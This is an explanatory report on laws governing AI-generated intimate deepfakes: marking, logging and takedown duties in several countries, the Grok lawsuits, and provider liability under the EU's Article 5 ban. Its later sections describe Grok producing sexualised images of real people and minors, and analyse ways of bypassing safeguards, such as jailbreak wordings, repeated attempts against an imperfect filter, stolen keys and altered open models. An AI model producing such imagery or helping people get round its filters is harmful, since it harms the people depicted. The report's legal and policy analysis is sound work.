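In China, a service may provide a video without a visible label if a user asks for one, perhaps because a label would spoil an advertisement. The user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling the video, and the service must keep logs, including information about who received it, for at least six months. The video must still carry a hidden label. The logging rule makes sense for tracing because a video without a visible label is more useful to someone who wants to deceive people.

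The record is also likely to contain the account holder's real name. Chinese rules from 2023 require services that generate synthetic media to verify users' identities, for example with a phone number or identity card. The same system could expose dissidents, a danger WITNESS has described. *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2025) lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the four bodies that issued the labelling measures.

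India's rules apply to intermediaries, which include social platforms and services for creating synthetic media. When an intermediary removes unlawful content after a court order or government notice, it must preserve the content and associated records for 180 days. It must also keep a user's registration details for 180 days after the account closes. Both rules are older than the 2026 amendments. They might not have preserved the prompt in the teacher's case, because the platform that removes a video often isn't the service that generated it.

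The 2026 amendments also require intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic media to warn users that unlawful use can lead to the loss of their account and the disclosure of their identity to the complainant. The complainant must be the victim or someone acting for the victim, and the disclosure must comply with other applicable law. Separately, government agencies can use a written order to require information for an investigation within 72 hours.

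This is the only law discussed here that provides for giving the user's name directly to the victim. It could spare someone like the teacher months of legal work, but an intermediary may still insist on a court order, since the rule depends on other law. The rule also carries a serious risk of error, because the teacher could have received the retired man's name before the police had checked anything. An intermediary should at least look for signs of a stolen account before it names the owner to someone who believes he made a sexual video of her.

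### What platforms must do with the marks

Most viewers and investigators find a video on a platform, where its metadata has often disappeared. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid large platforms, as far as technically feasible, from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users.

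These platforms must also check the content they distribute for such data, tell users whether it exists, and name the generator or camera if the data identifies it. Users must be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy of the content with the data intact. The download would especially help a lawyer, who could save the signed record with the video.

A platform might argue that it doesn't "knowingly" strip the data because its conversion software drops it automatically. That would be a weak excuse for a company that has known about the problem for years. The ban protects digital signatures and data about the system, but not data that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. A platform could therefore remove a filmmaker's name that the filmmaker's software had added by default, though it might have to do so without breaking the signature on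 the remaining data.

California has also adopted a law that prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

China already requires platforms to check uploads, and sorts the results into three groups:

| What the platform finds | How it must label the video |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | AI-generated |
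| No hidden label, but the user declares that the video is synthetic | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | Suspected of being AI-generated |

In each case, the platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If someone downloads the video and that metadata survives, an investigator can identify the platform that distributed it and ask the platform who uploaded it. The uploader may be only one of many people who shared the video, but their account is often the best place to start when the generator's mark is missing.

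China's measures also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or supplying tools for doing so. This ban applies to everyone, unlike the EU code's contractual ban on tampering.

According to LawStreet, India requires large social platforms to ask users to declare whether a post is synthetic before it is published, and to check the answer by technical means. Intermediaries also may not allow anyone to remove or change a label or identifier. Someone posting an intimate deepfake has a strong reason to lie, so the value of the declaration depends on the technical check.

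California's last group of duties concerns genuine footage. Cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 2028 must give users the option of a hidden disclosure with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time. The owner's name isn't required. The disclosure must be on by default where technically feasible and compatible with accepted standards. It could help a victim or journalist whose real recording someone dismisses as AI-generated, but it won't help trace a deepfake.

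### Removing copies without tracing them

A marking law has little effect on a video made on a home computer with a model that doesn't mark its output. A removal law can still help, because the victim only has to find a copy and report it.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act covers real and synthetic intimate images. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing them without consent took effect on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The ban covers publishing and certain threats to publish, so making an intimate deepfake and keeping it private doesn't break this law.

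The platforms' duties began a year later. They must remove an image or video within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The requester must identify the material, state in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and provide a signature and contact details. Nobody has to prove that the video is synthetic or which generator made it.

The word "identical" could limit the law's effect on video. A platform that relied on exact hashes instead of fingerprints might leave recompressed copies online until someone reported each one. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the platforms' duties, refers more broadly to removing "duplicates" in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), and it would be sensible to read the rule that way.

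The act covers websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. This clearly includes a public social network, but a company might dispute that it includes a private chat like the one where the teacher's video appeared. Removal can destroy evidence, because the act doesn't require the platform to preserve the file or the uploader's details. Before requesting removal, a victim should save the video, its address and the time of the post, and ask the platform to preserve its records. The advice to save the video doesn't apply to suspected CSAM, because keeping a copy can be a crime.

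A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 100 requests could cost a platform about $5.3 million. The FTC has set up a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, Newsroom America reports. As of early December, it did not appear to have brought a public case against a platform under the act.

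In June, the Justice Department seized websites that it said had published forged nude and sexual images and videos of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

India's deadlines are much shorter. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). For complaints from individuals about nudity or impersonation, including altered images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. The new deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI made it. Removing a video within two hours can spare a victim a great deal of harm, but it leaves little time to examine a disputed one. A platform may find it safer to remove satire or genuine footage than to risk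 missing the deadline.

### Britain's search for copies

Under the US rule, the victim has to find the video first. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, wants platforms to look for copies themselves. Since 30 September 2026, its codes of practice have recommended hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of hashes of known intimate images. Platforms can use another method if it works equally well.

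Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out which services should do this. They include pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users, if their risk of intimate image abuse is high. Large services should also do it if their risk is medium. They should check existing material as well as new uploads.

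Ofcom recommends StopNCII, a hash database run by the British charity SWGfL. The victim creates the hash on their own device, so the picture never leaves it and nobody else has confirmed what the picture shows. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should therefore have the upload reviewed. After that, it can remove further matches automatically if it is confident enough in the technology.

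Platforms should use perceptual hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. If their database doesn't support these for video, they can use cryptographic hashes, but these would miss most copies of a video that people have forwarded through several apps. The measure also covers only content that a service communicates publicly, so it wouldn't have found the teacher's video in a private parents' group.

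Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain. Blocking stops people in Britain from seeing the material on those services, but the video stays available elsewhere. Ofcom has also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it has not named, and has not published a decision in either case. When it launched the programme, Ofcom (2026) warned that a service that breaks its duties can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom also plans to consult by the end of the year on how platforms should meet a new British requirement to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

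### Penalties and duties compared

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per day, a provider that left out the marks for a full year would owe $1.825 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Only the Attorney General and local government lawyers can sue for the penalty, so a victim has to persuade one of them to act. SB 1000 also ended any earlier suit over conduct that the new text allows.

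South Korea's fines can reach 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. China's measures contain no fines and leave punishment to other laws. In India, an intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine.

| Law | Who must mark | Who must keep records of users or videos | Who must preserve marks | Who must remove videos | Penalty |
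|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers, and device makers from 2028 | Nobody | Large platforms, from 2027 | Nobody | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| China's labelling measures | Generating services and platforms, while users must declare synthetic posts | Services that supply videos without a visible label, for six months | Everyone, through a ban on malicious removal | Nobody under these measures | Set by other laws |
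| India's intermediary rules | Generating services and large platforms | Intermediaries, for 180 days after a removal or account closure | Intermediaries | Intermediaries, within two or three hours | Loss of protection from liability |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering generative AI | Nobody, for ordinary generated video | Nobody | Nobody | Up to 30 million won, after the grace period |
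| US Take It Down Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation for platforms, prison for publishers |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Nobody | Nobody under the hash-matching measure | Nobody | Platforms, swiftly once they know of the material | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

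## When is the provider responsible for what a bypassed safeguard lets through?

A provider can mark every video and keep careful logs, yet still run a service that makes intimate deepfakes for anyone who asks. The rules on marking, records and removal don't decide whether that provider shares responsibility with the user. Courts and regulators are working on that question mainly in cases involving Grok, where it is often doubtful that users had to bypass a safeguard.

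### Spicy mode and the surge on X

xAI launched Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in summer 2025. Users could turn a still picture into a short clip, choosing from a few preset styles, one of which was "spicy". A reporter for The Verge who tried it that August got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The reporter had picked an option from a menu, so this was not a jailbreak. xAI had decided to offer sexual video and had apparently not stopped the feature from working on a real person.

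The surge of December 2025 and January 2026 happened on X and consisted mostly of still images. In late December, X gave its users a quick way to edit posted pictures with Grok. They could also write a request under somebody's photograph, and Grok's account would post the result there publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures in which Grok undressed children, put them in sexualised positions or showed them suffering physical harm. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

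The estimate of 3 million sexualised images comes from a random sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help sort them. About 65% were photorealistic and sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. About 100 images in the sample appeared to sexualise children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

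With a random sample of that size, the larger figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less precise because it depends on so few images, and the sample is consistent with anything from about 18,000 to 28,000. The 23,000 is a central estimate, and some of those images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, although Vergnolle calls the figure a minimum and describes all the images as CSAM.

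The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimates more than chance does. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and didn't examine the prompts, so its figures don't show how many images depicted a real person who had not consented. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days sexualised women. Both estimates support the conclusion that Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale, but neither is a count of intimate deepfakes.

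Nobody has published a comparable estimate for video. Grok Imagine's videos were mostly on xAI's own app and website, where outsiders couldn't take a random sample. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 800 images and videos from Grok Imagine links that had become public. It judged that just under 10% of them appeared to sexualise minors, many in cartoon form. That percentage can't be applied to all of Grok's videos, because people had shared some of the links on a forum for pornographic deepfakes.

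### What victims have to prove

The lawsuits against xAI draw on four main kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the victim has to show | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Grok was unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer design was feasible | An online service is not a product, and the user caused the harm |
| Negligence | xAI failed to take reasonable care, which led to a foreseeable injury | The user's crime was the real cause |
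| Invasion of privacy or misuse of a likeness | xAI itself exploited or exposed the victim's image | The user chose the person and the picture |
| Federal child-exploitation law | The victim was a minor, and xAI committed one of the listed crimes | xAI didn't know about the material |

The last claim is the hardest to prove because those crimes generally require knowledge. It is also valuable to victims because federal law lets them claim a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their losses. A negligence claim requires less than knowledge. Under American law, a careless company may still be liable when someone else commits a crime, if the company should have foreseen it. After the first days of January, xAI could hardly claim that further requests of the same kind were unforeseen.

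A complaint of 18 November 2026 raises the question of responsibility in a case where tracing is not difficult, because the requests, the accounts and the resulting images were all public. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts replied to it by asking Grok for sexual images of her, and that Grok posted them, including some without her hijab. She also says that after she reported the images, X at first hid them only from her. If so, a victim could wrongly conclude that the images were gone and lose the chance to save them as evidence.

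xAI's general answer, as in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood, is that users are responsible. X's safety account took the same position in January, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

xAI's broadest legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. It protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection ends if the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. xAI can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, and that Grok only carried out the instruction, much as editing software does. The victims can reply that the user supplied an ordinary photograph and that xAI's system created everything unlawful in the result.

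The victims seem to have the better argument. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court allowed a negligent-design claim against Snap because it concerned the company's own product rather than its users' messages. Neither case involved generative AI, so a court could distinguish them. X has a stronger claim to protection when it only hosts a deepfake that a user made elsewhere.

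The known rulings in the victims' cases against xAI have been about procedure. On 30 July, a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. This matters for enforcement because victims may decide not to sue if they have to attach their names to the images. The women's case will also stay in California, Law360 reported in September. No court appears to have ruled on whether Grok's design was defective or whether Section 230 protects xAI.

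Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on another proposed class action, from August, which goes beyond the safeguards and alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok. If the plaintiff proved this, xAI would find it much harder to describe the images as belonging to its users. The claim would also depend on xAI's records of what it kept and what it used for training, much as Jane Doe 4's case depends on what xAI preserved for the police.

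### What Article 5 now forbids

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses responsibility more directly. It added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices, and both took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate CSAM. The other covers systems that generate realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent.

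Almost any capable video model could make such material if it had no safeguards, so the law limits when a provider is at fault. For a company that offers a system on the EU market, the rule is roughly

banned = intended for this use, or (foreseeable and reproducible, and without adequate safeguards)

The first alternative covers a nudification app, which is designed to make people in photographs appear naked. An app with that purpose is covered even if it has filters, unless it works only with consent. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a system intended for intimate material should have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. A mode like "spicy" would therefore need more than a box for the user to tick promising that they have permission. A consent record would also help an investigator, because a false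 one would show that the user had deceived the provider.

General-purpose video services come under the second alternative. It applies only if the abusive output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and users can get it without "significant technical modification". The provider's safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or people report. On the natural reading, a provider needs to do both, and doing one well doesn't excuse failing at the other.

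Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abusive output. "Sufficiently reduce" is more forgiving than the article's "reliably prevent", and the article prevails if the two conflict. But requiring perfect safeguards would make almost every video service unlawful, so a single jailbreak probably isn't enough to show a breach. The examples of safeguards include filtering prompts and outputs, cleaning training data, limiting use and giving people a way to report abuse.

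The ban on intimate material is narrower than the public debate about Grok might suggest. It doesn't cover cartoons, or realistic pictures of a partly nude person whose intimate parts don't show. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, but many of the bikini pictures in the 3 million estimate would still fall outside the ban. Removing Al-Khatahtbeh's hijab would not breach it either, however degrading that was. Under the recitals, victims can still use national laws on privacy, dignity and control of one's image.

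The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system in order to make the material, and it expressly covers those who get around a lawful system's safeguards. It would still not cover the former pupil who made the video of the teacher, because he acted privately, so his case would have to be dealt with under criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise producing and then publishing such deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

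Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 5. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €700 million, compared with €300 million for failing to mark its videos.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps has barely begun. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). One day into the ban, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites,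 according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### A prompt, a stolen key and an altered model

The test in Article 5 gives different answers for different kinds of bypass.

Suppose most people who try a certain wording can get a hosted service to undress people in photographs. The result is reproducible and nobody has modified anything, so the provider's defence depends on its safeguards and its response. If it had strong filters, learned of the wording on Monday and blocked it by Wednesday, a regulator would have little to complain about. If the same wording still worked a month after the first report, the provider would probably be in breach, although Article 5 doesn't set a deadline for the correction.

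Persistence can make even a rare failure reproducible. In OpenAI's hostile tests of Sora 2, the checks on finished videos blocked 98.4% of adult sexual content that used a real person's likeness, so 1.6% got through. If each attempt produced such a video and had the same independent chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.984ⁿ

The chance that at least one harmful video gets through is 15% after ten attempts, 50% after 43 and 96% after 200. The prompt filter would lower these odds, but they still rise with repeated attempts, so a provider can't rely on its filter's success rate alone. The provider also has to keep a log so that it can notice an account with dozens of refusals and suspend it.

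If someone steals a customer's key, the provider's responsibility depends on what the key let the thief do. If the thief got the same filtered service as the customer, the regulator would assess the filters as in any other case. If the key gave access to a version with weaker filters, which some providers offer to approved businesses, the provider would have to explain why a stolen key was enough to make intimate deepfakes. Once somebody reported the theft, leaving the key active would look like a failure to correct misuse. The customer who lost the key would not be in breach, because the customer didn't use the system to make intimate deepfakes.

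A modified open model is the hardest of these cases. If someone has to retrain the model before it will make abusive videos, its developer can argue that this is a significant technical modification, but the argument is weak if changing one setting is enough. Regulation 2026/1744 doesn't define how much change counts as significant, and the guidelines will need to. A developer that publishes only the model's weights might also argue that it hasn't supplied an AI system.

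Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the model was released. A developer can't recall copies already downloaded, but it can fix the next version and warn the sites that host the old one. Anyone who turns the altered model into a public nudification service becomes that service's provider and falls under the first alternative, whatever the original developer did. Running the altered model privately at home is again a matter for criminal law.

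Testing whether a service can produce CSAM may itself produce CSAM. The recitals give legitimate safety testing as an example of what a national "without right" defence can cover. A provider can't assume that its testers are protected in every member state, because the defence is available only where national law includes it.

### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

Minnesota's law against nudification technology on websites and apps is the first of its kind in the United States, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026) reports that xAI sued the state a few days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August.

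xAI argues that the law "imposes an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", in a passage quoted by Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*. American courts are suspicious of laws that single out speech for what it depicts, and usually require the state to show that it could not achieve an important aim with a narrower rule. xAI says that Minnesota imposes steep fines even for pictures that are not sexual or suggestive, according to Coleman (2026), in *Musk’s X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) adds two examples in its headline, a parody of a public figure and a picture that someone alters of their own body.

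The selfie is the harder example for the state to explain, since nobody in it needs protection from the person who made it. The EU avoids this problem by exempting consensual images, cartoons, and pictures that don't show intimate parts. Those exceptions are one reason the EU's lawmakers describe their ban as closely tailored. A state that wanted its law to survive a challenge could copy them without much reducing victims' protection.

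On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law, although the US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). This early ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Even if a court upholds a law like this in general, it can still find that the state can't apply it to a particular parody.

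### The Dutch order and the regulators

In March 2026, before the EU's ban existed, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, brought the case. xAI said it had added safeguards, but shortly before the hearing Offlimits showed that Grok could still make a nude video of a real person, and this one example was enough to cast doubt on xAI's assurance. The court didn't have to trace any user, because its order concerned what the system could do.

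Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has been slower, partly because the law it enforces was written for platforms. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 but decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the images on its network, but not how xAI built the system that made them.

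In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that, under certain conditions, accounts without proof of age could be used to view pornography that X should have blocked for them. X fixed this at once when Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and on 14 October Ofcom dropped that part of the inquiry, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision against X, and says it aims to publish an update before the end of the year.

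The European Commission opened its own investigation of X and Grok in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, and it was still pending on 3 December. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. In one report, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

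The gap in those reports could now also affect enforcement of Article 5. The Commission supervises AI systems built into platforms as large as X, and its starting point is the platform's own risk assessment. If X leaves Grok out, the Commission has to begin without the document that should show what X knew and what it did in response. The AI Office can still investigate independently.

The Commission has not fined X over Grok. Its €120 million fine on X in late 2025 concerned the blue checkmarks on users' accounts, and X is challenging it in court with the US government's support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

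### Does liability make services safer?

The argument for liability starts from who can prevent the harm most cheaply. A provider can block a type of request for every user at once, while the police have to trace offenders one at a time. In a famous judgment of 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reduced negligence to a comparison. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose that a better filter costs $1 million a year and would prevent 500 intimate deepfakes, each causing harm worth $10,000. The filter saves $5 million of harm, but the victims bear that harm, so a provider that looks only at its own accounts has no reason to buy it. Liability gives it one.

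xAI's conduct fits this account fairly well. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X restricted Grok's image editing only after governments and the public reacted, and corrected its age checks when Ofcom complained. Pressure didn't guarantee a good result, however. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the January restrictions, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. These examples also mostly concern regulators and publicity, so they are only indirect evidence of what damages awards would achieve.

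The opposing argument is that a provider shouldn't pay for a crime that somebody else chose to commit. This argument is strong against strict liability, under which a company would owe the same damages whether it had excellent filters or none. A careful company would then gain less from its care, and might refuse lawful requests, such as those for medical pictures, satire or ordinary beach scenes. Some offenders would also switch to models on their own computers.

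That argument has much less force against a rule like Article 5, which doesn't apply to a provider that has taken adequate precautions and corrects what goes wrong. Holding xAI responsible for weak safeguards wouldn't release the user from liability either, since a court can hold both liable for the same injury. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the EU lawmakers who negotiated the new rules, called them "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for apps built for the purpose, but for general video services the law is closer to a duty of care. Parliament's proposal had already exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

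Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing its existing rules. The Dutch order partly supports her, because the court issued it without such a ban. But the Digital Services Act applies to platforms, so it wouldn't cover a small nudification app that hosts nothing, while Article 5 does.

Liability could also make tracing harder. A provider's logs can be evidence against it, so a company worried about lawsuits may prefer to delete them early. Article 5 partly counters this incentive, because a provider has to show that its safeguards work and that it corrects misuse, which is difficult without records. The recitals suggest that providers with control over their systems should track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law, but set no period for keeping the evidence.
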